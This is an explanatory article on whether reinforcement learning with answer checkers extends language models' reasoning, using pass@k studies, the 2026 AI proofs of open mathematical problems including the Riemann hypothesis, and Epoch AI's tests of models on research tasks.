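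A checker can correct an error that most of the teachers share. If 40 percent of the model's attempts at 36 + 59 give 95, training with the checker makes that answer more common, even though a vote among the attempts would pick 85. This training gives the model information that wasn't in the human text, namely which of its own attempts worked.

But the checker scores only the final answer, so training also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a one-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt, that happens 99.2 percent of the time. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

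### Whether the training adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. It compared models before and after such training using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

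An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

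A wrong argument can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in one set of school mathematics questions. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 of these, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that current training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did expand the range of problems it could solve.

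One reply was that the training had been too short. In May 2025, a team at Nvidia reported training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model outperformed its base model over a wide range of k and solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. Yue and colleagues had presented their result as a limit of current methods and called for training at larger scale and with more interaction.

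*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) describes a method that finds problems a model can barely solve or can't solve at all, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models improved on both pass@1 and pass@256. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning alone.

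Making a model more reliable at each step can also give it a new ability on long problems. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate to 90 percent per step, the model finds the proof in about 12 percent of attempts. It can now solve a problem that was out of reach, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

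### The mathematical results of 2026

During 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that no person had solved. One reported advance was partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a well-known conjecture from 1859. It puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the zeros of a certain function, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of those zeros behave as it requires. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, drawing on decades of human research, had raised this minimum to 67.2 percent.

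In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. People had done much of the groundwork. In 2013, Hou and Luo used computer simulations to find a way a related set of fluid equations might break down, according to Quanta Magazine.

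On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27 percent. Forty-two percent of the papers came with a complete proof that a computer could check. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof of one result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

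On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. By early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

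Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by trying enough cases, made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### How the systems found the proofs

The companies have disclosed little about how they trained these models, but somewhat more about how they ran them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 papers amount to a success rate of about 9 percent, counting partial solutions. Each result took roughly three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost per result at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts.

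The Riemann proof involved much more human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is adapted from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which relies on a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find in the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced that notion with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, a suggestion Alpöge writes would astonish fellow mathematicians.

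Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems he considered as far apart as possible. The trick, which he had used several times, replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and said that mathematicians are known for having only a few tricks that they reuse again and again.

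So at least some of the proofs reuse human methods in places where nobody had thought to apply them. As in the question about the mayor, the pieces were available but nobody had put them together, although finding the right pieces is vastly harder here. It is less clear whether the systems have also invented methods. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but Aaronson wrote it three days after their release, before mathematicians had understood those ideas. The explanation of the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), so separating the proof's new ideas from its old ones may take a long time.

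### Research without a checker

The same kinds of models do less well at everyday research. The research group Epoch AI tests them on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and judges them by the standard it expects of its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent, but none of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

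In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Reusing ideas can't be the whole explanation, since Sauer's trick was also an existing idea. The other weaknesses seem to explain more. In mathematics, a system can try many approaches and discard the failures because a checker can test each proof, so solving 9 percent of 4,000 problems counts as a triumph. A research plan has no such test, so training has no reliable score to work with, and making more attempts doesn't help if the model can't tell its good plans from its bad ones.

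The comparison is imperfect, however, because the proofs came from unreleased models and an expert guided the work on at least the Riemann proof, while Epoch AI tested publicly available models. Epoch AI's standard also reflects the preferences of one organisation. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the gap varies with the kind of work.

### Experience or pretraining

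The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay that AI systems must learn from experience to go beyond human knowledge. A system that imitates human thought inherits its mistakes. In their example, a system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To do better, a system has to act on the world, observe what happens and learn from it. In mathematics, they cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

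On the other view, pretraining supplied most of what the later training uses. Yue and colleagues' results support this directly, since the base models could already produce most of the successful reasoning. The difference in the amount of feedback also supports it. Pretraining scores a model on every token, while a checker gives at most one bit of information, a right-or-wrong mark, for a solution that may run to thousands of tokens.

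But a model can learn a lot from a few bits per attempt. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, became far stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. It could start without human games because even random moves sometimes beat an equally random opponent. Random tokens practically never form a proof, so a language model needs pretraining to produce enough correct proofs for a checker to reward. Needing pretraining doesn't limit what the model can learn afterwards.

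The two views differ most in their predictions. If later training mainly draws out what human text made possible, gains should slow as those possibilities run out. If models can learn from their own discoveries, each result should make others possible. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof gives a little support to the second prediction, because it begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, less than six weeks before he and Claude finished.
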